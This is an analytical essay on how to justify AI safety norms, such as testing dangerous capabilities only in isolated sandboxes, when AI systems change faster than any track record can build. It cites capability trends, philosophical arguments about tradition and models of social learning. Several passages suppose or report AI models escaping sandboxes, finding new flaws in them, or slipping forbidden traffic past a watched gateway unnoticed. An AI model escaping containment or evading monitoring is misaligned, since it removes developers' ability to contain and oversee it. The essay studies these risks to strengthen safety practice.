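# Justifying AI safety norms for fast-changing systems without a long track record

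## What has to be justified, and why experience runs short

A safety norm is a rule or standing practice that people expect one another to follow to prevent harm from a system. Some norms are written into law, others into technical standards or company policies, and many are unwritten professional habits. A safety measure is the concrete safeguard that a norm requires, such as a test, a filter or a locked room.

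People mostly trust such practices because they have worked for a long time. The evidence is a track record, which consists of the recorded results of using a practice or system and the conditions of use. The definition includes the conditions because "no accidents in twenty years" is weak evidence without knowing what happened in those years.

AI developers have much less experience to draw on. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared AI with two older fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts numbers on a short list of risks, the ones that could damage a reactor core. The Food and Drug Administration generally wants studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. For his AI example, a system that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, Karnofsky found no such systems to study, no incidents,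 no statistics from which to estimate a frequency, and no high-assurance safety programme to copy. He thought that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades. Since he wrote that in December 2024, there have been incidents to study in some other areas, especially break-ins to computer systems, but the best-known date only from 2026.

### The example: testing in isolation

The example from here on is the norm that developers test dangerous capabilities only in an isolated computing environment. A dangerous capability is an ability that could do serious harm outside the laboratory, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The isolated environment, which engineers usually call a sandbox, is one or more machines from which programs cannot reach the internet, the developer's other systems or anyone else's data, except perhaps through a few channels that staff watch. In a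 typical test, staff put the model in the sandbox with some tools and a mock company network, tell it to break in, record its commands and wipe the machines afterwards. The test is meant to show the developer what the model can do while the sandbox contains any damage from unwanted behavior, but containment failed in several sandboxes in 2026.

Sandboxing comes from software security and long predates the AI systems it is now used to contain. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program so that it passed information to nobody except its caller. He found leaks hard to prevent, because a program could signal to an outsider just by varying how busy it kept the machine. In 1993 *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, by Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, used the word "sandboxing" for a technique that altered a program's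 instructions so that it could write or jump only within its own region of memory. Browser makers later built sandboxes for code from unknown websites, and malware analysts began opening suspect files in virtual machines, simulated computers that they could discard afterwards.

All that use makes up a real track record, but a practice's success has depended on background conditions, which are facts about the system, its users and its surroundings. For a sandbox, these include that the program inside could not discover a new flaw in the sandbox, that the engineers had closed the network routes they meant to close, and that few people controlled access. When the program was a computer virus with a fixed set of behaviours, nobody needed to write down that it could not invent new attacks.

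Forecasting from the record requires assuming that the chance of failure is the same in the period observed and the period predicted. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. Let *p* be the chance that something dangerous gets out in a single test run. A thousand clean runs suggest that *p* was small during those runs, but they suggest that *p* will be small in the next thousand only if it has not changed. People seldom state this assumption, but anyone who says "it has always worked, so it will work" relies on it.

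### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that the isolation norm is justified may mean that *the measure works*. This is a claim about the environment, that nothing harmful gets out whatever the model does inside. Past runs, deliberate attempts to break out, and analysis of the design all provide evidence about it.

Or they may mean that *following the norm is reasonable on present evidence*. This also depends on the burden the norm imposes, the stakes and the alternatives, so it can be true even when nobody knows how well the measure works. Suppose an isolated test environment would stop only half of all attempted escapes. Using it is still sensible if setting it up takes a few days of engineering and the alternative is to run the same tests on a machine with an open internet connection, because it halves the expected harm. But staff who trust the environment may run tests that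 they would not have dared to run without it, and if that more than doubles the number of attempted escapes, the expected harm increases.

A third possible meaning is that *a common rule is worth keeping even if another rule would be better*. When every developer isolates its tests in roughly the same way, auditors know what to check, outsiders can compare results across companies, and a developer that drops the practice under commercial pressure stands out. The relevant evidence is about whether people and firms comply and whether they could agree on a replacement, which research on sandbox software can't show.

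Arguments go wrong when people use evidence for one of these claims to support another. If every laboratory uses sandboxes, that is some reason to keep the common rule but hardly any reason to think that sandboxes prevent escapes. Conversely, an escape shows that one sandbox failed, but not that testing without a sandbox would have been wiser.

Many of the AI companies' early safety policies make most sense as claims about what is reasonable for now. In an "if-then commitment", a company promises to apply certain safeguards if its models reach a certain capability. Karnofsky pointed out that the early ones were openly provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, OpenAI marked its own "Beta", and Anthropic expected to correct course often, contrasting its policy with the relatively stable biosafety levels that biological laboratories use. Karnofsky approves, since waiting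 for rigour could take decades. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigour and ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves its open questions. (He is married to Anthropic's president, as his article discloses.) This is a persuasive case for adopting a rough norm early, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work. A company may revise its safeguards often and still not make them effective.

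### How fast the systems change

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and that from then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI's figures, the longest lead after GPT-4's was held by OpenAI's o1 and lasted a little over three months.

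The top of the rankings has kept changing since June. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

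A change of leader is only a rough sign of change, because a new model may lead by a fraction of a point, scores shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index, and developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks. The growth of the top score is a better sign. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year.

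A point on the index has no obvious meaning, but it can be roughly converted into the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this length by the time a human programmer would need. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five index points corresponds to a doubling of the task length that a model manages 80% of the time. Fourteen points a year would then mean nearly three doublings, or about sevenfold growth. Even if a model stayed at the top for only seven weeks, task length would grow by about 30% in that time.

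Naam cites the rule to attack it. He argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that models succeed 80% of the time on real work of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. The index's estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the task length inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts would lead one to expect. Measurements of the longest task lengths are uncertain too. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. So sevenfold is probably too high for ordinary office work. It is harder to say whether it is too high for the isolation norm, because breaking out of a sandbox is more like a benchmark task than office work, in that the goal is clear and success is easy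 to check.

The pace may also be rising. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models' scores had climbed an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when every developer's models are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,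 so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

For any multiple above one, a year of experience gathered now covers more change in the systems than a year gathered in 2024 did. A rule such as "trust the practice after two years without an incident" then gets weaker over time, even though its wording stays the same.

Review also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more models in the meantime.

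### The people and the setting change too

New models are the most visible change, but a track record can also become outdated because different people use or attack a system. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models without the developer's controls. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight models scored about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. An ability available only behind one company's filters in spring may therefore be available to anyone by autumn. AI use is also spreading. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8 that near-daily use had more than doubled.

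A sandbox's setting includes all the software around it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of July 8 counted around 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. These are disclosures, not attacks, and the software may end up safer if the organisations repair the flaws. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers can use, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A sandbox is software too, so a developer testing a model of this kind can no longer assume that the model will not discover a new flaw in the sandbox.

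The system, the people and the setting can all change within the same few months, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. When there have been no failures, it is just as hard to tell whether a safety measure worked or nobody had yet put it under strain.

### Many uses, little time

A popular AI service has a short history but accumulates many uses quickly. One that answers ten million requests a day handles 490 million in the seven weeks before the next model arrives. If a fault occurs once in a million requests, the operator sees about ten cases on the first day and nearly 500 over the seven weeks, which is ample for finding the cause and checking the repair. For failures that are common, visible and minor, AI developers may learn faster than engineers in most older industries could.

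The same calculation gives a worse result for rare failures. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in a billion requests, with the same chance on each request. The expected number of failures in seven weeks is 0.49, and the probability of seeing none is about 61%. The operator would more likely than not retire the model without ever seeing the fault. This is largely why engineering standards for critical equipment require far more operation than most people would guess.

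More uses do not help us detect delayed failures sooner. If a model writes a subtle weakness into a company's software and a thief exploits it a year later, seven weeks of observation will miss the attack, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Catastrophic failures pose a different problem, because the norm exists to prevent the events we would learn from. Some failures also go undetected. If a model escaped its sandbox without triggering an alarm, the log would show a normal run.

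A large sample can also be a narrow one. Ten million requests from ordinary customers on one day reveal little about how a system would handle a single determined attacker, and they all involve the same model in the same setting. The isolation norm has even less relevant experience behind it, because only tests of dangerous capabilities count, and no developer runs those on the scale of its public service. Its one advantage is that the sandbox may stay the same when the model inside it changes, so part of the old record still applies.

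The next sections cover what long use of a practice can show, whether past conditions were similar enough, and how far an old record can be relied on after a change. They then cover two other grounds for trusting a measure, understanding how it works and testing it before use. The last topics are how to decide while doubt remains and when to review a norm.

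## What the long use of a practice can show

The age of a practice shows only how long people have kept it. Anyone who treats age as a reason for trust has to explain what happened in those years that would have removed a bad practice, or at least exposed it. Most such explanations come from writers on customs and constitutions. The explanations differ a good deal in what must have happened in the past, and some require less time than one might expect.

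### Practices that outlast their rivals

The selection argument is that surviving practices are probably good because worse ones dropped out. Sunstein (2007), in *Due Process Traditionalism*, traces its most elaborate version to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek thought that rules about property and promises spread because the groups that followed them grew faster than other groups. Nobody had to like the rules or understand their effects. For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

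- People tried several versions of the practice.
- The worse versions caused losses, so that people gave them up or the groups that used them shrank.
- People passed the surviving version on without changing it much.
- The background conditions stayed the same throughout and are the same today.

If all four conditions hold, the version of the practice that survived is probably better than the others people tried, but there is still no reason to think it is better than versions nobody tried.

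Harpine (1993), in *The Appeal to Tradition*, gives an example of a practice that lasted because people without it died in greater numbers, though no one knew why. Several Mediterranean populations eat large amounts of fava beans, although the beans cause a serious and sometimes fatal illness in people with an inherited trait. The trait is common in these populations, and they know the danger, so an outside adviser would surely have told them to stop. But researchers whom Harpine cites found that the gene behind the trait also gives some resistance to malaria, and that eating the beans adds to it. Where malaria was common, bean eaters survived in greater numbers and passed the habit on to their children. If a government drained the swamps to get rid of the mosquitoes, eating the beans would still cause the illness but would no longer bring the benefit.

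Sunstein objects to Hayek that anyone who borrows the idea of evolution must name the process that removes bad customs and the standard by which the surviving ones count as good. Both are easy to name in biology but not for moral customs. A ban on contraceptives, one of Sunstein's examples, could last for generations without making a society more likely to survive.

Safety norms exist to prevent harm, so the standard for judging them is clear, but it is doubtful that the norms that fail this standard are the ones companies drop. Customers and investors reward AI companies for delivering useful models early. A company that skips a precaution saves time whenever nothing goes wrong, so competition can remove good safety practices as easily as bad ones.

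The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell made a related criticism of conservative appeals to cultural evolution in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). Cultural selection favours norms that spread and persist, whether or not they benefit the group. A norm may persist because it helps an elite keep its position, or because people punish anyone who breaks it. The criticism has less force when a bad practice fails quickly and obviously. For example, a climber whose knot slips falls at once, and other climbers stop using that knot.

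### Harpine's conditions

Harpine suggests examining the circumstances in which a traditional practice developed, because it is often too hard to work out whether the practice is sound. The environment should have been stable for a long time, and the group should be doing well with the resources it has. People should have had real alternatives and tried them, and the practice should not have survived through power alone.

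Harpine once saw an appeal to tradition that met hardly any of these conditions. When he proposed a youth choir to a church committee, the members replied that the church had never had one. The church was losing its young people, and industry and social strife had changed the community around it. The traditions were also only about thirty years old, which he considered far too short a time to weed out unsound practices.

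His condition about power comes from the case of peasants. Their customs are usually well suited to a life in which landlords and tax collectors take any surplus, and may be the best available response to oppression. But peasants never had the option of living without oppression, so the survival of their customs cannot show that they are better off than they would be without it. The same applies whenever people in charge have suppressed or ruled out an option. If developers have never tried a fully disconnected test site because it would cost too much, the survival of cheaper sandboxes is no evidence that the sandboxes are safer.

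A change in the environment can make a good practice harmful even if the practice stays the same. The Betsileo, a farming and herding people in Madagascar, hold elaborate ceremonies for the dead, with feasts that hosts and guests both contribute to. These feasts were once many peasants' only chance to eat meat, and in some regions a committee made sure people gave only what they could afford. Then the government extended its control over some regions and taxed the feasts there, in a way that moved income from the poor to the rich. Some rich families stopped contributing to their own ceremonies, while poor families could fall into hopeless debt. When an anthropologist asked the Betsileo why they held the ceremonies, they answered that it was the custom. This was still true after the tax, so they could not tell from it that anything had changed. People who know why a practice works at least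 know which changes to look out for.

Even where selection works, it may be too slow. In *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, Vermeule (2007) discusses judges who trust old rulings over new laws, and points out that a practice can improve steadily and still never become good, because the conditions it has to suit keep changing. A new law may suit present conditions better than a rule that has been improving for a century under different ones, and if conditions change again soon, the old rule never catches up. Selection therefore has to be fast relative to the change in conditions. Thirty years may be too short for a church's practices, but it could be ample for a practice that people test every hour.

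### The pooled judgement of many people

The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke gave another reason to respect old practices. Each person's own stock of reason is small, he wrote, so people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages." Vermeule and Sunstein both interpret this with the Condorcet jury theorem, a result in probability. If each member of a group is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If everyone who kept a practice in effect voted for it, a long tradition has the votes of a very large group.

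By the same theorem, if each of 101 members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Large numbers make a group reliable only when its members are more often right than wrong and are all answering the same question.

Sunstein doubts that people who follow a tradition are answering the question we now want to ask. He imagines that Americans have always let married couples have as many children as they like, and that in 2050 the country sets a limit of four. Earlier generations accepted unlimited families in their own circumstances, so if a new disease or severe overpopulation led to the limit, they never considered whether families should be unlimited under those conditions. Similarly, engineers who relied on sandboxes for browser code were judging only whether the sandboxes would hold that code.

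The votes must also be independent. Vermeule notes that if nine people in a group of ten follow the tenth, the group has only one effective vote. He derives from this what he calls the Burkean paradox, that the more people follow a tradition because they trust its wisdom, the less wisdom it contains, since they add no judgement of their own. Someone who knows little is sensible to copy those who came before, but a long line of sensible copiers can end up repeating the first person's mistake.

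Sunstein thinks such chains of copying usually break once people notice the practice fails. But they can last if dissent would damage people's reputations or if nobody gets a clear sign that anything is wrong. Both seem possible with sandboxes, since an engineer may hesitate to call the industry's standard method inadequate, and an escape may go unnoticed.

Shared biases reduce the value of the vote further. Vermeule suspects that judges all overrate legal procedure because they had the same training. Adding people who are worse at the task can sometimes improve a panel of experts, if the newcomers tend to be right where the experts are wrong. Following Jeremy Bentham and Blaise Pascal, he also objects to treating past generations as the more experienced ones, because people alive today have seen how earlier decisions turned out. An engineer in 2026 knows about containment failures that nobody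 could have taken into account in 1993.

### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would first make the reformer find out what the fence is for, and might then let him remove it.

This advice only requires the reformer to find out why the fence was built before removing it, whether or not the fence is good. If he learns that a farmer built it to hold a bull that died years ago, he can take it down. The advice applies to new fences as well as old ones, because someone who put up a fence last week presumably had a reason too.

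The advice is harder to follow when nobody knows the reason for a practice. The Betsileo could only say that their feasts were the custom. No one in the Mediterranean started eating fava beans to treat malaria, so a reformer who learned why people grew them, presumably for food, would have missed their most important benefit. And if he must discover a rule's purpose before removing it, he can never remove a rule that has none. Under a more workable version, he would search for both the rule's intended purpose and its actual effects, and search harder the more damage a mistake could do.

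### Tolerable results in varied circumstances

The political theorist Xavier Marquez claims less for old institutions than Hayek did. In *Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism IV.5* (2010) and the longer post it follows, he defends a resilience argument that a practice that gave tolerable results in many different circumstances will probably do so in new ones. He doesn't claim that the practice is the best one, or even that it caused the tolerable results. His example is the US constitution, which has lasted more than two hundred years with few changes to its basic structure.

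Marquez finds the idea in Plato's *Statesman*. A visitor from Elea argues that the best policy would adjust constantly to circumstances, but that this takes expert knowledge which nobody has, or which nobody can tell apart from a good imitation. The second-best policy is to stick to the laws under which the city has survived so far. The visitor assumes that these laws are wrong, but not wrong enough to have destroyed the city.

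Marquez uses a landscape to illustrate when this makes sense. Height stands for how well a policy works. The landscape has many deep valleys, a few low hills and one high peak, and its shape keeps changing. A traveller on a low hill who cannot see far has little reason to set out for the peak, because most routes lead into a valley. The argument is therefore strongest when we know little about which change would be an improvement, when a bad change could be disastrous, and when the practice has already survived several changes in circumstances. Marquez applies it to a country's basic institutions, but he is more willing to experiment with particular laws, where mistakes do less harm and we may know more about what works.

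Unlike selection, resilience does not require stable conditions. The evidence for it is stronger when conditions have varied, so two years in ten different settings may count for more than twenty years in one.

Marquez also describes a case, taken from the political theorist Russell Hardin, in which this kind of reasoning went badly wrong. The people of St Kilda, an island off the coast of Scotland, are believed to have treated the cut umbilical cords of newborns with a mixture of dung and oil from the fulmar, a seabird. Many of the babies soon died of tetanus. The first known death was in 1798 and the last in 1891, and around the middle of the nineteenth century eight out of ten children died this way. By the time people understood the cause and adopted antiseptic methods, the population could not recover.

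Marquez admits that, on his own argument, the islanders had good reason to be cautious. They were losing so many children that another mistake might have ended the community, and they had no particular reason to suspect the oil. But the community's survival was too coarse a measure of whether the norm worked. The community lasted for decades while most of its infants died, so the norm passed that test for almost a century. If the islanders had compared deaths among treated and untreated babies, they might have found the cause within a few years. The case is also a weak example of resilience, because the norm had lasted in one small place rather than in varied circumstances.

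The absence of a catastrophe so far is an equally coarse measure of how well a sandbox works. A developer learns much more by recording each unexpected connection and each failed attempt to escape.

### When copying pays

The arguments so far don't establish how fast conditions can change before relying on an inherited practice becomes a mistake. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a simple model of copying that lets us derive an exact answer.

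In each generation, conditions change with probability *u*, and a change makes every existing practice wrong. Using the right practice gives a payoff of *b*, and using a wrong one gives nothing. People can check for themselves which practice is right, which always succeeds but lowers their payoff by *c*, or they can copy a random member of the previous generation without lowering their payoff.

Someone who checks always gets *b* − *c*. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone in the previous generation has checked, so a copier is right unless conditions have just changed. A copier therefore gets *b*(1 − *u*) on average. Copying is better if *b*(1 − *u*) > *b* − *c*, which simplifies to *u* < *c*/*b*.

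Suppose checking uses up 30% of the value of the right practice, so *c*/*b* = 0.3. If *u* is 0.1, the first copiers get 0.9*b* while checkers get 0.7*b*, so copying spreads. If *u* is 0.4, copiers would get only 0.6*b*, so nobody should copy.

As copying spreads it becomes less rewarding, because copiers increasingly copy other copiers. Let *s* be the share of people who copy and *q* the average share who have the right practice. Everyone who checked is right, and a copier is right if the person copied was right and conditions have not changed since. So

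*q* = (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *u*)*q*, which gives *q* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *u*)).

A copier now gets *b*(1 − *u*)*q*. Copying stops spreading when this has fallen to *b* − *c*, the payoff from checking. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*c*/*b* − *u*) / ((*c*/*b*)(1 − *u*)).

With *c*/*b* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.1 this is 0.2/0.27, so about 74% of people copy.

At that point everyone gets 0.7*b*, whether they copy or check, which is what they would have got if nobody had ever copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox. Copying spreads because it benefits the first people who do it, but in the end the population is no better off. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, remark that this is not strictly a paradox, although it went against many researchers' intuitions.

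In the model, a practice last checked *k* generations ago still fits only if conditions have not changed since then, which has probability (1 − *u*)^*k*. The table gives this probability for *k* = 10, along with the long-run results of copying when *c*/*b* = 0.3.

| Chance of change per generation (*u*) | Share who copy | Share with the right practice | Chance that a practice last checked ten generations ago still fits |
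|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | 71% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 78% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | less than 1% |

A generation here can be any period between one opportunity to learn and the next. A practice that nobody has checked for ten periods is still fairly likely to work if conditions change in only 2% of periods, but it is almost worthless if they change in 30%.

The middle columns show that at *u* = 0.1, 22% of people have the wrong practice, whereas everyone would have the right one if everyone checked. The population still does as well as it would if everyone checked, but only because fewer people have to check. The share with the wrong practice is even larger when conditions are more stable, because so many people copy that few notice a change. That may be a reasonable trade-off for recipes, but it is a poor one if each wrong practice could let something dangerous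 out.

High stakes also lower the threshold. If the right practice is worth a hundred times the cost of checking, *c*/*b* is 0.01, and copying is better than checking only if conditions change in less than 1% of periods. An imperfect check raises the threshold. By the same algebra, if a check finds the right practice only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.02, because people who copy give up less by not checking. For a sandbox, then, the high stakes strengthen the case for checking, while the difficulty of checking reliably weakens it.

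### Better ways of copying

The copiers in Rogers's model are unusually careless because they never check whether a practice works. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (Wu, Dale and Hawkins, 2024) reviews later models in which the paradox disappears because people choose carefully whom to copy or switch between copying and checking. One such strategy is to copy first and check only if the result is disappointing. This works well when a bad result is easy to see, but helps much less when the bad result is a rare disaster.

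Deffner and McElreath also changed the model, adding age groups to study when the young should copy the old. Rogers's paradox remained. But if the right practice helps people survive, those with a wrong one die earlier, so the share of people who have it right rises with age, as the selection argument predicts. Changing conditions have the opposite effect, because the old learned their practices longest ago and those practices are more likely to be outdated.

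For a population that grows slowly, they found that older groups are better adapted if

*p* < 1 − *u* / (1 − *σ*).

Here *p* is the chance that a young person acquires the right practice, and *σ* is the survival rate of people with a wrong practice divided by that of people with the right one. In one comparison, these survival rates were 85% and 93% per time step, so *σ* is about 0.91. If conditions change in 1% of time steps, older people are better adapted whenever *p* is below about 88%. If conditions change in 5% of time steps, that threshold falls to about 42%. At 10%, older people are not better adapted at any value of *p*.

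In the same comparison, 98% of the population came to copy under selection through survival, against 38% when the right practice affected only the number of offspring. Given enough time without a change, the whole population became well adapted, which checking alone could not achieve because it succeeded only half the time. But after a change, the population took longer to recover because so few people were checking.

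In simulations with changing conditions, a strong preference for copying older people spread only when copying often failed, as it did in 30% of attempts in one set of runs. When conditions changed often, but not so often that most people checked for themselves, a preference for copying the young spread instead, because only the young were likely to have learned anything since the last change. An old practice therefore deserves extra trust only if bad practices eliminate their users faster than conditions change. A poor sandbox seldom puts an AI company out of business, so an established company's use of a design is weak evidence that the design is safe.

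Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2023), in *Social learning and memory*, simulated people who could remember several practices and tended to forget the ones they rarely used. The tendency to copy others rose as conditions became less stable, and stayed high. However, the environment switched back and forth between two states, so a remembered practice became useful again after the next switch. The people could also see how well each practice worked for others. A developer whose models keep getting more capable does not return to earlier conditions, and it cannot easily see how close another company's sandbox came to failing.

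### Practices that are only a few years old

Of all these arguments, Chesterton's advice applies most easily to a young practice. Suppose an engineer wants to give a model being tested in a sandbox internet access so that it can download some software. She should first find out why her colleagues blocked that access. They probably still work at the company, so she can ask them, whereas a reformer of ancient customs cannot ask the people who started them. If her colleagues wanted to stop the model from reaching other people's machines, she can look for a safer way to supply the software. Asking may prevent a careless change, but she will not learn from it whether the sandbox would contain a model that tried to escape.

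Pooled judgement doesn't need a long history either. Three teams that examine a sandbox design without seeing one another's conclusions provide more independent judgements than a hundred companies that copied the design from a market leader. The teams would have to judge whether the design can contain the model that the developer is about to test. It would help if they had different backgrounds, since engineers with the same training may all overlook the same way out of the sandbox.

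The selection argument applies to some parts of the isolation norm. Attackers constantly look for flaws in browser sandboxes and virtual machines, and developers repair or replace the designs that fail. A few years of this may involve more trials than a village custom gets in centuries. But most of those trials involved human attackers and ordinary malicious programs. There have been far fewer tests of dangerous capabilities, and a developer that fails to notice an escape will keep using the same design. The containment failures of 2026 could start proper selection if the companies publish enough detail for others to recognise the same weakness in their own sandboxes.

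A young practice can also be resilient if it has already faced varied circumstances. There is better evidence for a sandbox design that has contained twenty models, on different tasks and under different teams, than for one that has contained the same model for five years. But if all twenty were weaker than the next model, the design has not been tested against greater capability, which is the difference that matters most. Containment has already failed in several sandboxes, so a defender of the norm also has to say which failures are tolerable.

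Marquez's reasoning is still useful against a proposal to abandon isolation, because running the tests on connected machines could lead straight into one of his deep valleys. It is a much weaker objection to stricter isolation. Another barrier may cost money and slow the tests, but it is unlikely to cause a disaster that the weaker sandbox would have prevented.

Rogers's model gives a rough idea of how soon a copied sandbox design becomes unreliable. Suppose a developer tests seven new models a year, and each has a 10% chance of having an ability that defeats the sandbox. A design that was sound a year ago then has a 0.9^7, or about 48%, chance of still being sound. Seven successful tests by another company on its own weaker models would do little to raise that chance.

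## Judging whether past conditions are similar enough

A sandbox's success with twenty earlier models is evidence about the next model only if the old and new situations are relevantly similar, meaning alike in the background conditions on which the sandbox's success depends. Counting shared features can mislead. A new model may have the same developer, architecture, interface and price as its predecessor and differ only in being able to find unknown flaws in software, yet the sandbox might fail to hold it. Conversely, a browser script from 2008 and an AI model from 2026 have little in common, but neither can send data over a network from a computer that has no network hardware.

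### Which past cases count

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics may be correct, yet they support opposite advice for John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis whose doctor is deciding whether to send him there. This is the reference class problem, which arises because every case belongs to many classes with different past frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use.

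The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. They still need to know which evidence should fix the belief, and a theory that leaves this open gives them no guidance. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith's chance of benefiting is low given that he is English and high given that he has tuberculosis. These two statements don't conflict, but his doctor still has to decide which one to act on.

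A common rule, due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis, if there are reliable statistics on them. For a new AI model, the narrowest class is runs of that model in that sandbox, and there are none before the first test. The developer has to use a broader class, and there are many to choose from.

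Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raised a deeper version of the problem. Suppose a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are green, those first examined in 2031 will be green, and if all are grue, those will be blue. Goodman asked which regularities we may project from the cases we have seen to those we haven't. He answered that we should prefer terms that people have long used in successful predictions.

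That advice is less helpful with a new technology, because the familiar terms may be the wrong ones. Apart from break-outs prepared by human attackers, the old evidence about sandboxes fitted two generalisations equally well: that sandboxes contain the programs people run in them, and that sandboxes contain programs that cannot find new flaws in them. Few engineers had reason to choose between these while no program could find new flaws by itself.

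John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), doubts that any general rule can separate good projections from bad ones. We can infer from some samples of bismuth melting at 271°C that all bismuth does, but we can't infer from some samples of wax melting at 91°C that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is good because of a chemical fact: samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. Anyone who projects a safety record should likewise be able to name the fact that makes the projection reasonable.

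Critics of Norton reply that we learn such facts by induction too, so each one needs a further fact behind it. Norton accepts this but thinks these chains of facts lead back into ordinary scientific knowledge without requiring a universal rule. The criticism is a useful warning for safety work. The claim that programs do not invent attacks was itself a generalisation from the programs of the time, and someone needed to check it again once programs changed.

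### Comparing how the old and new cases work

The facts that make a projection reasonable are often about mechanisms. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) discusses how toxicologists decide whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats also causes it in people. Their reasoning seems circular, because to know that rats are a good guide they would already have to know how people respond, which would make the rat studies unnecessary. Steel proposes comparing the mechanism only at the stages where the two species are likely to differ.

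One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats at doses that hardly affect mice. The liver turns the poison into a reactive compound, which attaches to DNA unless enzymes neutralise it first. Mice neutralise it much better than rats do. Researchers could therefore focus on how well people neutralise the compound, and they found that people resemble rats more than mice.

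Steel adds that late stages are especially informative, because a difference at an earlier stage matters only if it affects a later one. If every route out of a sandbox passes through one gateway, a developer can watch the gateway without anticipating everything a model might do inside. This shortcut fails if a route bypasses the gateway, or if forbidden traffic looks like permitted traffic when it arrives there.

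Howick, Glasziou and Aronson objected in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (2013) that people often understand mechanisms too poorly to know where the differences are. This objection is serious for AI models, whose inner workings are hard to interpret, but less so for the sandbox, since engineers designed it and can inspect its code.

Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) uses the term "support factors" for the other things that must be present for a cause to have its effect. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes, but when California reduced class sizes statewide from 1996, the results were disappointing. The Tennessee schools had enough rooms and qualified teachers for the experiment. California suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers, hired many who were not fully qualified,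 and took over rooms that schools had used for other purposes.

A simplified version of Cartwright and Hardie's equation is

Y = a + bX + W.

Here Y is the outcome, X is the measure, a is a starting level, and W stands for causes that act independently of the measure. The strength of the measure's effect is b, which depends on the support factors. If an essential factor is missing, b is zero and the measure has no effect. A successful trial shows that b was above zero where the trial happened, so anyone who wants to use the measure elsewhere has to find out which factors made it work there.

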